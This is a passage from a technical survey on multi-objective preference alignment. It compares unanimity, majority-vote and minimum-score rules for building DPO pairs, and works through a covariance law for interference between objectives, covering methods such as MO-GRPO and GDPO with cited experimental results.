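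He and Maghsudi's own method, PAMA, is a reinforcement learning method that doesn't compare gradients. It works with advantages, which measure how much better an output scored than expected. PAMA sets negative advantages to zero and then uses the weighted average of the objectives' advantages that is closest to zero, which is the smallest of them. An output with advantages of 2 and 0.5 counts as 0.5, and one with advantages of 2 and −1 counts as zero. The model therefore learns only from outputs that did better than expected on every objective. He and Maghsudi tested PAMA on models from GPT-2 to LLaMA-2 7B. DPO doesn't use advantages, and the closest equivalent would be to train only on pairs whose labels agree across objectives.

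## Building preference pairs that respect every objective

Developers can handle conflict between objectives in the dataset and leave the DPO loss unchanged. They score several answers to each prompt on every objective, use a rule to decide which pairs to keep and which answer is better, and then run DPO with one gradient per step. The unanimity rule keeps a pair only if every objective favours the same answer. Majority voting prefers the answer that wins on more objectives. Minimum selection ranks answers by their lowest score on any objective.

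### Three rules on the same four answers

The table gives invented scores for four answers to one risky request.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Accuracy | Harmlessness | Total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 2 | 19 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 7 | 9 | 19 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 5 | 12 | 3 |

Four answers make six pairs. The next table shows which answer each rule labels as better, with summed-score labelling for comparison.

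| Pair | Unanimity | Majority | Lowest score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | dropped | A | B | A |
| A and C | dropped | A | C | tie |
| A and D | dropped | A | D | A |
| B and C | dropped | C | B | C |
| B and D | B | B | B | B |
| C and D | dropped | C | C, on total | C |

Unanimity keeps one of the six pairs. If ties are allowed, it also keeps the pair of C and D, since C is better on two objectives and equal on the third. It drops every pair that contains A, so the dataset has no information about whether A's helpfulness makes up for its low harmlessness. Majority voting keeps all six pairs and labels A, the least harmless answer, as preferred in every pair that contains it. Minimum selection ranks B first and A last, so it gives the pair of A and B the opposite label from majority voting.

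### Requiring every metric to agree

If every objective prefers the same response in a pair, no choice of weights can reverse that label. Requiring unanimity therefore differs from labelling by summed score only in that it removes the pairs on which the objectives disagree.

Removing opposed pairs also differs from weighting the losses equally, which keeps the margins of those pairs near zero. Without them, the model's ranking of A against B depends on how it generalises from the remaining pairs.

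*Multi-Metric Preference Alignment for Generative Speech Restoration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; AAAI proceedings, March 2026) tested unanimity on models that restore noisy or distorted speech. Its dataset, GenSR-Pref, has about 80,000 pairs in which one output beats the other on perceptual quality, signal quality, preservation of the spoken content and similarity to the speaker's voice. Both outputs in a pair come from the same type of model. A masked generative model, which fills in hidden parts of the audio, supplied 69,456 pairs for the main experiment. An autoregressive model, which generates audio piece by piece, supplied 3,354, and a flow-matching model, which gradually turns noise into speech, supplied 3,428.

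DPO on these pairs improved all three types of model. On one test set of degraded speech, perceptual quality (scored from 1 to 5) rose by 0.52 for the masked model, 0.39 for the autoregressive model and 0.64 for the flow-matching model. Human listeners also preferred the trained models, with win rates of up to 54.5%.

The next table compares unanimous pairs with pairs chosen by a single metric, using the autoregressive model and a different test set.

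| Metrics used to choose pairs | Signal quality | Perceptual quality | Content | Speaker similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 3.294 | 4.556 | 0.788 | 0.894 |
| All four | 3.331 | 4.850 | 0.803 | 0.904 |
| Signal quality | 3.317 | 4.600 | 0.792 | 0.896 |
| Perceptual quality | 3.300 | 4.810 | 0.785 | 0.896 |
| Content | 3.291 | 4.612 | 0.804 | 0.901 |
| Speaker similarity | 3.285 | 4.577 | 0.792 | 0.901 |

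Unanimous pairs gave the best result on every metric except content, where they were 0.001 behind. They beat three of the single-metric runs on those runs' own metrics, perhaps because a difference that appears on all four metrics is less likely to be noise. For the flow-matching model, unanimous pairs gave the best result on all four metrics.

The masked model showed a trade-off, with each single-metric run beating the unanimous run on its own metric. The gap was clearest on content, where the single-metric run scored 0.861 and the unanimous run scored 0.834. The unanimous run's scores are identical to those in the main experiment, which used 69,456 pairs, although the ablations were meant to use about 3,000 pairs per model. The unanimous run may therefore have lost these comparisons despite training on more data.

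These comparisons support using several metrics, but they don't show that unanimity is the best way to combine them, because the baselines include neither a weighted sum nor a majority vote.

Some metrics can still get worse when every training pair favours the output that is better on all four. On recordings with echo, DPO lowered the autoregressive model's content score from 0.726 to 0.715 and its speaker similarity from 0.943 to 0.940. Results were worse when Zhang and colleagues trained the masked model on the flow-matching model's pairs. Perceptual quality rose, but signal quality fell from 3.308 to 3.232, content from 0.822 to 0.802 and speaker similarity from 0.955 to 0.946.

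Zhang and colleagues also tried using the original clean recording as the better answer in every pair, and the model collapsed. They explain that the model could increase the margin just by making every other output much less likely. So for unanimity to work well, both answers should come from the model being trained, or at least from one of the same type.

### Ties and contested pairs

Requiring a strict improvement on every objective can remove many useful pairs, especially when scores are coarse. In *GPDPO*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with a reinforcement learning method for models that call software tools. The method adds a DPO-style loss on pairs in which one answer dominates the other. Dominance allows ties on some rewards, so the method keeps pairs that the strict requirement would discard.

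The rewards in the ablation were correctness and the length of the model's reasoning. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on 597 test questions was 64.99% when the dominance rule allowed ties and 63.48% when it didn't. Ordering answers by summed reward gave 61.81%, slightly below the 62.48% of a baseline without the added pairs. This is the most direct test here of dominance against a sum, and dominance did better. But the rule with ties beat the sum by only 19 questions, and each figure comes from one evaluation of one training run.

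Sampling more answers can also recover some of the lost data. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, many answers scored above their group's average on one reward and below it on another. With two rewards, 88% of these answers still dominated, or were dominated by, at least one other answer to the same prompt. In the invented example, C conflicts with A and B but still forms a usable pair with D.

Adding more samples doesn't teach the model how to settle a real trade-off, though. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, showed this with an artificial problem whose Pareto front is known. They labelled random pairs under two reward functions, kept those on which the labels agreed, and ran DPO. The resulting policy missed large parts of the front, as did policies trained on one objective's labels or on labels from a weighted reward. Maximising one reward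 subject to a minimum on the other came close to the front. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes agreement-only data as a sparse and biased signal because it leaves out every case with a meaningful trade-off.

With a weighted reward, the developer can at least move the model along the Pareto front by changing the weights and training again, but keeping only the pairs on which all objectives agree offers no such control. Agnihotri and colleagues also used this agreement-only DPO as a baseline for language models, and on Mistral-7B it scored lowest of six methods on both objectives in all four tests.

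One way to keep contested pairs is to label them as ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* modifies the DPO loss to give ties their own probability. In translation and summarisation, adding tied pairs to the data lowered performance under ordinary DPO, but not when they were labelled as ties under the modified loss. The labelled ties also kept the model closer to the base model. This result may not apply to conflicting objectives, because the tied answers were roughly equal, while conflicting objectives can strongly favour different answers.

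*Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) uses a looser rule for image generators. It takes the better image from the upper Pareto frontier and the worse one from the lower frontier. This provides more pairs, but the better image need not dominate the worse one. Among the four invented answers, the rule could rank A above D even though A is less harmless.

### Following the majority

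*BalancedDPO* (Tamboli, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, April 2026) applied majority voting to image generation. Four automatic metrics each get one vote on every pair of images, whatever the metric's scale or the gap between the two images' scores. The Human Preference Score (HPS) and PickScore predict which image people would choose, CLIP measures how well an image matches its prompt, and the fourth metric scores aesthetic quality.

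If the four voters split evenly, the formula returns zero and the pair has no effect on training, although according to the accompanying text the second image wins.

Tamboli and colleagues argue that averaging the losses of disagreeing metrics cancels their gradients and stalls training, while a vote always gives a clear direction. Some of that cancellation is useful because it reflects real disagreement. If the losses are averaged with equal weights, a pair that splits the metrics three to one has a target margin of log(0.75/0.25), or 1.10, and a pair they agree on has an infinite target. Majority labels give both pairs an infinite target, so training treats the split pair like the unanimous one.

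Majority votes can also be inconsistent across pairs. Suppose three objectives rank three answers as X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y. A majority then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. The three margins around this cycle must add up to zero, so no policy can satisfy all three labels. If the pairs are equally common, DPO's loss is lowest when every margin is zero.

In their main experiment, Tamboli and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image model, for 2,000 steps. Every 100 steps, they replaced the base model in the loss with the current model. Each replacement resets the margins to zero, and the loss then measures change from the new base model, so it no longer ties the model to its starting point. They compared the result with the original model and with DiffusionDPO, a version of DPO for image generators that learns from people's overall choices. Each model generated five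 images per prompt, and the model with the highest-scoring image won.

BalancedDPO won 73.1% of comparisons with DiffusionDPO on HPS, 73.4% on CLIP, 66.0% on PickScore and 69.7% on aesthetics, using prompts from the training dataset. It also beat DiffusionDPO on all four metrics with three newer image models. These comparisons favour BalancedDPO because its training labels came from the same metrics used to score the images. High win rates can also come from small changes in score. The average aesthetic score rose from 4.486 before training to 4.503 after, while the standard deviation across the untrained model's images was 0.105.

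The table compares variants by their win rates against the untrained model, in percent.

| Variant | HPS | CLIP | PickScore | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDPO | 70.7 | 57.2 | 56.2 | 52.9 |
| Majority vote, fixed base model | 63.0 | 60.9 | 47.1 | 53.9 |
| One metric, updated base model | 82.5 | 62.3 | 46.1 | 43.4 |
| Sum of raw scores | 69.7 | 31.7 | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| Sum of normalised scores | 84.3 | 42.5 | 60.3 | 62.2 |
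| BalancedDPO | 85.2 | 78.5 | 64.3 | 69.4 |

With a fixed base model, majority voting did worse than DiffusionDPO on HPS and PickScore and only slightly better on the other two metrics. The strong results therefore depend on combining the vote with an updated base model.

The raw sum is a weak baseline. Aesthetic scores vary more than twice as much as CLIP scores and about eight times as much as HPS, so they influence the total most. Normalising the scores removes most of the disadvantage on HPS, PickScore and aesthetics, but a large gap remains on CLIP. The CLIP result is hard to interpret because the normalised sum lost to the untrained model on CLIP but won 60.5% of comparisons against DiffusionDPO, which had itself beaten the untrained model. Win rates can form such cycles, but this one is a reason for caution about the size of the gap.

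Training on a single metric produced much clearer imbalances. The model trained on HPS alone won 89.9% of comparisons on HPS but only 14.5% on aesthetics. The model trained on PickScore alone won 43.8% of comparisons on PickScore, so single-metric training did not always improve even the metric it trained on.

Majority voting can sacrifice an objective when the others outvote it. When Tamboli and colleagues trained the larger model SDXL with BalancedDPO, it beat the untrained version in 98% of comparisons on HPS and 88% on CLIP, but only 44% on aesthetics. Its aesthetics win rates on two other sets of prompts were 42% and 66%. The whole-number percentages suggest about 100 prompts per set, so the two aesthetics results below 50% could be chance, although majority voting does permit such losses.

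This is a serious weakness for a safety objective. In the invented example, helpfulness and accuracy outvote harmlessness in every pair that includes A, and even a harmlessness score of −100 wouldn't change any label. The choice of metrics also sets implicit weights. HPS and PickScore both predict human choice, so it gets two of the four votes.

Tamboli and colleagues allow explicit weights on the votes, but with three metrics these offer little control. If one weight is larger than the other two combined, that metric determines every label. Otherwise, apart from exact ties, the result is the same as a simple majority. A developer could instead drop the pairs in which the majority's choice is more harmful, but this loses data, as requiring unanimity does.

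### Ranking answers by their weakest objective

*MINT* (Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) chooses one pair per prompt by comparing each answer's lowest score across the objectives. The answer with the highest minimum becomes the preferred one, and the answer with the lowest minimum becomes the rejected one. The total score breaks ties. In the invented example, this rule prefers B to A, although A ties for the highest total.

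They place the rule on a scale of generalised means. For two scores a and b,

M_p(a, b) = ((a^p + b^p) / 2)^(1/p).

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, as p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean √(ab), and as p approaches minus infinity it becomes the minimum. An answer with scores of 0.9 and 0.2 has an average of 0.55, a geometric mean of 0.42 and a minimum of 0.2. An answer with two scores of 0.5 gets 0.5 in every case, so it loses under the average and wins under the other two. Selecting by the minimum is also Tchebycheff scalarisation with equal weights and equal ideal values, applied to each answer separately.

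Tu and colleagues tested the rule on emotional-support conversations and price negotiations. At each turn, the starting model wrote eight candidate replies, with different prompts steering it towards the task or towards rapport. A frozen Llama-3.1-8B model then scored each reply from 0 to 1 for achievement and, separately, for emotional quality. They left out any turn where the minimum scores of the best and worst replies differed by less than 0.25. The 300 support conversations produced 1,956 training pairs, and the negotiations produced 725. Training used ordinary DPO with β = 0.1.

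On 406 turns from unseen support conversations, average achievement rose from 0.53 to 0.72 and emotional quality from 0.47 to 0.71. The average minimum rose from 0.37 to 0.64, and the average gap between the two scores fell from 0.26 to 0.16. The improvement was smaller in negotiation, where the average minimum rose from 0.583 to 0.657 over 103 turns.

The large gain in emotional support partly reflects a weak starting model. Tu and colleagues had fine-tuned this model on human conversations before DPO, and it deteriorated over long dialogues. In simulated conversations of ten turns, its average minimum was 0.147, compared with 0.292 after MINT and 0.315 for the original model before any fine-tuning. MINT was well ahead of the original model on the first turn, but the two were level by the fifth. In negotiation, MINT's advantage over the starting model shrank from 0.077 on the first turn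 to 0.001 over eight turns. Tu and colleagues conclude that minimum selection helps most when the starting model is badly imbalanced, and only while it remains so.

They present minimum selection as a remedy for additive weighting, but they report no model trained on pairs chosen by a weighted sum. Both scores rose in the support experiment, where the same judge selected the pairs and scored the results, but pairs chosen by their sum might also have raised both. The rejected reply may be weak on both objectives, since a reply that scores 0.1 on each has a lower minimum than one that scores 0.9 and 0.2. In that case, the minimum and the sum may choose the same pair. The results show that the whole procedure can improve both scores, but not how much of the improvement comes from using the minimum.

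Minimum selection depends on how the scores are scaled. In the invented example, adding 5 to every harmlessness score does not change any labels under unanimity, majority voting or summed scores. But the lowest scores of A, B, C and D become 7, 6, 3 and 3. A, previously rejected, is now preferred, and D is rejected because it ties with C and has a lower total. An objective that the developer scores more strictly than the others will determine more of the minimums and so have more influence on training.

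Using a common scale from 0 to 1 doesn't remove this problem, because a harmlessness score of 0.6 may not be as acceptable as a helpfulness score of 0.6. The developer still has to decide which levels count as equally good, which acts as a set of weights. MINT also uses explicit weights. In emotional support, its emotional score weights acknowledging feelings at 0.40 and tone and timing at 0.30 each, so a reply can still make up for bad timing with warmth.

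## When a weighted score improves one metric and harms the rest

In a weighted score, warmth can offset bad timing within a single reply. Over a whole training run, a gain on one objective can likewise offset losses on others, so the score rises even though the model gets worse on most of what the developer measures.

### A test with DPO

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Property-Driven Protein Inverse Folding with Multi-Objective Preference Alignment*, compared a weighted score with separate objectives in protein design. Their models do inverse folding. The prompt is a backbone (the three-dimensional path that a protein's chain should follow), and the answer is a sequence of amino acids that should fold into that shape. The base model was ProteinMPNN, which is widely used for this task.

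The preliminary test had two training objectives. Initial Guess is a confidence score from the structure predictor AlphaFold2 when it starts its prediction from the target shape. Higher is better. Evolutionary perplexity measures how unusual the sequence is according to ESM-2, a protein language model. Lower is better, because natural-looking sequences are often more soluble and easier to produce.

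Training alternated between sampling and DPO. In each round, the current model generated several sequences per backbone, predictors scored them, and each sequence in the better half of the ranking formed a pair with one in the worse half. The baseline, weighted-score DPO, used summed-score labelling, which ranked the sequences by a weighted sum of their Initial Guess score (weight 0.6) and perplexity score (weight 0.4).

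The multi-objective model, MoMPNN, used the same weights but kept a separate set of pairs for each objective and drew equally from both sets. Its loss adapts MODPO's, with an offset equal to the weighted gap on the other objective. At the start of training, when the margin is zero, a pair on which the objectives agree, with an offset of 1, gets a gradient weight of σ(1) = 0.73. A pair on which they conflict, with an offset of −1, gets σ(−1) = 0.27, so the first pair moves the model 2.7 times as strongly. This calculation leaves out the factor for the objective's own weight, which the paper handles inconsistently. Its main formula multiplies by the weight, but its derivation, like MODPO's, divides by it.

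Hou and colleagues generated 16 sequences for each of 100 validation structures and used another program, ESMFold, to predict how each sequence would fold. RMSD is the average distance between the predicted and target structures, and the TM score measures their overall similarity. pLDDT is ESMFold's confidence, and recovery is the share of amino acids that match the natural sequence. ESM-IF and InstructPLM are existing models used for comparison.

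| Metric | ProteinMPNN (base) | Weighted-score DPO | MoMPNN | ESM-IF | InstructPLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSD (lower is better) | 3.658 | 3.783 | 3.706 | 4.033 | 7.196 |
| TM score (higher) | 0.823 | 0.811 | 0.825 | 0.805 | 0.683 |
| pLDDT (higher) | 82.09 | 80.74 | 82.28 | 80.55 | 74.77 |
| Evolutionary perplexity (lower) | 6.843 | 5.843 | 6.205 | 6.538 | 6.946 |
| Recovery (higher) | 0.441 | 0.410 | 0.431 | 0.509 | 0.607 |

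Weighted-score DPO had the best perplexity of all five models, about 15% below the base model's, but it was worse than the base model on the other four metrics. MoMPNN improved perplexity by 9%. It was slightly better than the base model on TM score and pLDDT, and slightly worse on RMSD and recovery.

Lower recovery isn't necessarily a loss, since many different sequences can fold into the same shape, and Hou and colleagues found that higher recovery was not associated with better designs. The drops in the three structural metrics matter more, but they are small and the table gives no error estimates.

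The table also leaves out Initial Guess, the other training objective. In a separate plot of the training rounds, Initial Guess fluctuated under weighted-score DPO and began to decline from the sixth round, while MoMPNN improved both objectives. The decline was from a peak, so the score did not necessarily fall below the base model's.

The metrics' different scales may explain part of the result. Initial Guess lies between 0 and 1, while perplexity was around 6, and the description of weighted-score DPO includes no rescaling step. With raw scores and weights of 0.6 and 0.4, raising Initial Guess by 0.2 adds 0.12 to the total, while lowering perplexity by 0.5 adds 0.20. Perplexity could then decide most of the labels despite its smaller weight. MoMPNN is less prone to this problem because each objective labels its own pairs. The test therefore shows that a weighted score can favour one metric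 at the expense of others under DPO, but not that a well-scaled score would.

Metrics that are not among the objectives can still get worse when the objectives are kept separate. In a larger experiment, Hou and colleagues trained for heat stability and TM score. The stability score rose from 0.769 to 0.947, but solubility fell from 0.719 to 0.704. When they added perplexity as a third objective, solubility rose to 0.731 and stability was almost unchanged at 0.946.

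Training on a single objective can cause similar damage. In *ProteinOPD*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a protein language model on 100 sequences chosen for heat stability. Stability improved greatly, but the model became much worse at generating plausible proteins.

### Which objectives a small step improves

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a condition for when a small training step on a combined score s improves a given objective. The step maximises the average of s minus a KL penalty for leaving the current model p, with coefficient 1/η. This is the same problem as in the first section, with p in place of the base model and 1/η in place of β. The new distribution is therefore p(y) · exp(η · s(y)), rescaled to sum to one. When η is small, exp(η · s) is approximately 1 + η · s, and after rescaling

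p_new(y) ≈ p(y) · [1 + η · (s(y) − s̄)],

where s̄ is the average score under p. Averaging objective i's reward over the new and old distributions and subtracting gives the covariance law:

change in average r_i ≈ η · Cov(r_i, s).

The covariance is computed over the model's own answers to each prompt, then averaged over prompts. An objective improves if answers with high combined scores also tend to score higher on it, and gets worse if they tend to score lower.

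Suppose a model gives two answers to a risky request equally often. Answer A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, while B scores 0.4 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, A's combined score is 0.76 and B's is 0.50. The covariance between an objective and the combined score is the product of the two answers' probabilities, their difference on that objective and their difference on the combined score. For harmlessness this is 0.25 × (0.2 − 0.9) × (0.76 − 0.50) = −0.046, and for helpfulness it is +0.033.

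A step with η = 1 adds 0.26 to A's log-odds, which raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.565. Average harmlessness falls from 0.550 to 0.505 and helpfulness rises from 0.650 to 0.682, both close to the law's prediction. After ten such steps, harmlessness is 0.25, helpfulness is 0.87, and the combined score has risen from 0.63 to 0.74. The harmlessness covariance has shrunk to −0.012 because the model now gives A 93% of the time. A covariance near zero late in training can therefore mean that harmlessness has already fallen.

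The sign of the harmlessness covariance can also change during training. If we add a third answer, C, which scores 0.9 on both objectives, and start with all three equally likely, the covariance is still slightly negative, so average harmlessness first falls from 0.667 to 0.660. But C has the highest combined score, so it becomes more common, and this turns the covariance positive. After ten steps, average harmlessness is 0.76.

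For a weighted sum of two objectives, the covariance splits into two parts:

Cov(r_1, s) = w_1 · Var(r_1) + w_2 · Cov(r_1, r_2).

An objective's own reward never contributes to lowering it, so the objective can fall only if its reward is negatively correlated with the other one. For a single prompt, objective 1 falls when that correlation is below −(w_1 · sd_1)/(w_2 · sd_2), where sd is the standard deviation of a reward across the model's answers. With equal weights and equal standard deviations, the correlation would have to be below −1, which is impossible. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8 and equal standard deviations, a correlation below −0.25 is enough. With equal weights but standard deviations of 1 and 5, a correlation below −0.2 is enough.

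The law carries over to DPO with a small change. The covariance of r_i and the summed score s equals half the average product of the gaps in r_i and s between two independently drawn answers. Labelling pairs by summed score keeps only the sign of the gap in s, so the initial effect on objective i depends on the average gap in r_i between preferred and rejected answers. If the preferred answers score lower on r_i on average, training initially lowers that objective. A developer can calculate this average gap before training, as long as the training pairs come from the base model.

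### Interference across nine algorithms

Lu and Jiang use the term cross-objective interference for training that improves some objectives while others degrade. They tested nine algorithms, all with reinforcement learning rather than DPO. Five combine rewards: linear weighting, dynamic weighting, a Lagrangian method that enforces minimum scores, smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation, and PAMA. The other four (MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO) combine gradients.

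The main task was MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, with three rewards of 0 or 1. A response earns the accuracy reward for the right final answer, the clarity reward for a marked answer with visible steps, and the conciseness reward for being shorter than the average of all training responses so far. Lu and Jiang count a run as showing interference if one objective falls from its peak by more than both the noise level and 15% of its range, while another objective improves after that peak.

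The paper tested the nine algorithms and its own method, COVER, on three models. Interference occurred in 19 of the 30 runs, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. Eighteen of those 19 runs used one of the two Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters, and one used Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The pattern was similar under GRPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, with interference in 21 of 30 runs. Combining gradients did not prevent interference. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, accuracy fell the most with MGDA, which combines gradients, dropping 0.42 from its peak.

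To check whether unstable reinforcement learning alone explained the fall in accuracy, Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base only on accuracy. Accuracy fell 0.059 from its peak and ended at 0.535. With all three objectives and linear weighting, it fell 0.141 and ended at 0.359, so instability explains only part of that fall.

The model trained on all three objectives traded accuracy for brevity, averaging 113 tokens per response compared with 505 for the accuracy-only model. Brevity was also an objective, so the lower accuracy isn't necessarily a failure of optimisation. The conciseness reward keeps favouring shorter responses without limit, because its threshold falls as responses get shorter. When Lu and Jiang trained on conciseness alone, responses shrank to two tokens and accuracy fell to zero. A reward with a fixed length limit might have produced less interference.

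Gradient conflict doesn't explain the falls in the other metrics well either. On the three models where Lu and Jiang measured it, the similarity between the objectives' gradients was mostly positive or near zero. To a first approximation, a small step along the weighted sum of the gradients cannot worsen any objective when no two gradients conflict. This calculation leaves out overly large steps, noisy gradients, and differences between training and test prompts, all of which are possible causes.

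### Falls from a peak and falls below the base model

The definition of interference covers models that end below their peak accuracy but above where they started, as well as models that end below where they started. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, accuracy starts at 0.020, peaks at 0.500 and ends at 0.359, still far better than the base model. On the instruction-tuned version, training lowers accuracy under every method except PAMA, which barely changed the model. Accuracy under the other methods starts at 0.48, peaks at 0.53 to 0.58 and ends at 0.38 to 0.46. Among larger models, accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 0.50 to 0.38 on Llama3.1-8B and from 0.74 to 0.51 on Ministral-8B, but rose from 0.31 to 0.80 on Qwen3-8B-Base.

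The table shows results for linear weighting on five tasks. The first two rows use the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model, and the others use its instruction-tuned version. The last column gives the share of training prompts on which the objective had a negative covariance with the combined score.

| Task and objective | Start | Peak | End | Prompts with negative covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, accuracy | 0.020 | 0.500 | 0.359 | 0.0% |
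| School mathematics, accuracy | 0.080 | 0.900 | 0.848 | 0.0% |
| Programming, tests passed | 0.565 | 0.565 | 0.424 | 0.0% |
| News summaries, coverage | 0.241 | 0.241 | 0.054 | 1.9% |
| Safety questions, helpfulness | 0.390 | 0.722 | 0.717 | 28.6% |

The sign of the covariance predicted these outcomes poorly. Programming and summary coverage fell below the base model's levels even though almost no covariances were negative. On the safety questions, helpfulness rose despite a slightly negative average covariance. The law was more accurate on a sixth task, which tested instruction following. There, helpfulness had a negative covariance on 42% of prompts and ended 0.04 below its starting value, while the share of instructions the model followed rose by 0.19.

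Lu and Jiang attribute the mismatches to the law's assumptions. It covers only one small step and assumes that each answer's probability can change freely, whereas updating a network for one prompt also affects its answers to other prompts. The size of the covariance was more informative. On the school problems, accuracy's covariance averaged 0.057 during the first 35 steps, when accuracy rose quickly, and 0.009 afterwards.

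Neither the law nor gradient conflict explains why the choice of model matters so much. Lu and Jiang suggest that training on the combined score stalls more easily when the model gives the best answer a very low probability. They prove that training cannot stall under certain conditions, but the quantities involved require too much computation to calculate for real models, so this explanation is untested. An individual objective can also fall even when the combined score converges perfectly.

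### Raising the weight of an objective that lags

Lu and Jiang's proposed remedy, COVER, keeps a moving average of each objective's covariance with the training signal. When an objective's average is below a target, it raises that objective's weight in proportion to the shortfall. It never lowers a weight directly, although raising one reduces the others' share of the total.

On competition mathematics with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, a covariance target of 0.40 for accuracy raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435. Accuracy also fell less from its peak (0.101 instead of 0.149), but conciseness dropped from 0.959 to 0.859. A target of 0.15 made no difference. The covariance never reached targets of 0.20 or more, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step, and with the 0.40 target that weight ended at 74% of the total. A developer could get much the same result in these runs from a fixed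 schedule that steadily raises the weight on accuracy.

COVER helped less elsewhere. In programming, the test pass rate still fell from 0.565 to 0.475, a drop of 0.090 compared with 0.141 without COVER. It also failed to prevent the collapse in summary coverage, which lost nearly half its value in the first ten steps, when its share of the weight had risen only from 33% to 35%. On a 7-billion-parameter model, a target of 0.10 helped, but higher targets gave unreliable results. Lu and Jiang acknowledge that COVER protects one objective at the expense of conciseness and doesn't produce a Pareto improvement.

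### Rewards on different scales

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples a group of answers to each prompt and adds up each answer's rewards. It subtracts the group's average from each total and divides by the standard deviation of the totals. This result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the answer's probability.

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) calculates the correlation between the advantage and each reward. When the rewards are uncorrelated with each other, this equals the reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the summed rewards. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their sum has a standard deviation of √26, or 5.1, so the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. The first reward then has almost no effect on training, even though the weights are equal.

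MO-GRPO standardises each reward within the group before adding them up. In the example, each reward's correlation with the sum becomes 0.71, and multiplying a reward by a positive constant no longer has any effect. If two rewards have a correlation of ρ, each has a correlation of √((1 + ρ)/2) with the sum of the standardised rewards. This is positive unless ρ = −1, and when it is positive, neither objective gets worse, to a first approximation.

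This protection depends on having only two objectives and weighting them equally. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the second objective falls once the correlation is below −0.25, even after standardising. With three equally weighted objectives, if the first has a correlation of −0.6 with each of the others, its covariance with the sum is 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the first objective gets worse.

Ichihara and colleagues tested GRPO and MO-GRPO on English-to-Japanese translation, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, GRPO raised readability from the base model's 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. Some of its outputs were in simple English instead of Japanese, which scored nearly full marks on the readability metric. A GPT-4o-mini judge preferred GRPO's output to the base model's only 35.6% of the time. MO-GRPO raised accuracy to 0.66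 and readability to 0.69, and the judge preferred its output to the base model's 68.8% of the time.

The readability metric was also flawed. In translation to Chinese, 68.7% of the GRPO-trained Llama model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% for the base model and 5.6% for MO-GRPO. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for output in the wrong language, GRPO's share of such outputs fell to 1.2% and its win rate rose from 33.2% to 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%. Fixing the metric removed most of GRPO's disadvantage, although the sum still gave readability more influence.

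Standardising cannot create improvements when the objectives are opposed. In another experiment, one reward came from a model that prefers long answers, while the other favoured answers close to a reference length. GRPO raised the first reward but lowered the second. MO-GRPO left both almost unchanged. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome, but a developer would have trained a model for almost no gain.

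The equivalent step in DPO is to standardise each reward before computing weighted totals or reward gaps. Ichihara and colleagues found that using means and standard deviations estimated once, before training, also prevented the problem in translation. These statistics vary between kinds of text, so a developer with mixed data may need separate estimates for each. Loss weighting avoids the problem because each objective's labels record only which answer is better.

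*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) standardises rewards separately for another reason. With two rewards of 0 or 1 and two answers, GRPO gives the same advantages whether the better answer satisfies one more reward than the other or two more. GDPO gives advantages twice as large when it satisfies two more. However, GDPO still gives no signal when the two rewards are exact opposites. For example, if two of three answers satisfy only the first reward and the third satisfies only the second, the standardised rewards cancel, although Liu and colleagues present this as a case that GDPO handles.

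### Objectives that are easier than others

One objective can dominate even when the rewards have the same scale. Liu and colleagues trained reasoning models on mathematics problems with two rewards, each either 0 or 1, for giving a correct answer and for staying within 4,000 tokens. On the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, the length reward had nearly reached its maximum after about 100 steps, while correctness dropped. This happened under both GRPO and GDPO, although correctness later recovered better under GDPO.

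On the 7-billion-parameter version, accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, fell from 55.4% to 50.2% with GRPO and to 53.1% with GDPO. The share of answers over the length limit fell from 85.6% to 2.1% with GRPO and to 0.2% with GDPO. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed that share, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly raised it.

Giving the length reward only to correct answers was more effective. With this reward, GDPO scored 57.7% on AIME, above the base model, and 12.3% of its answers exceeded the length limit. GRPO scored 53.3%, and 29.2% of its answers exceeded the limit.

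The covariance law helps to explain why this works. Let C be 1 for a correct answer and L be 1 for a short one. If correct answers tend to be long, Cov(C, L) is negative, and a large enough weight on length makes accuracy fall. The conditioned reward is the product C · L, and

Cov(C, C · L) = E[C · L] · (1 − E[C]),

which is never negative. Suppose 60% of the answers are correct, and half of the correct answers and 90% of the wrong ones are short. The covariance with correctness is then −0.096 for the original length reward and +0.12 for the conditioned one. In practice, correctness still dipped slightly early in training, so the law again describes only part of what happens.

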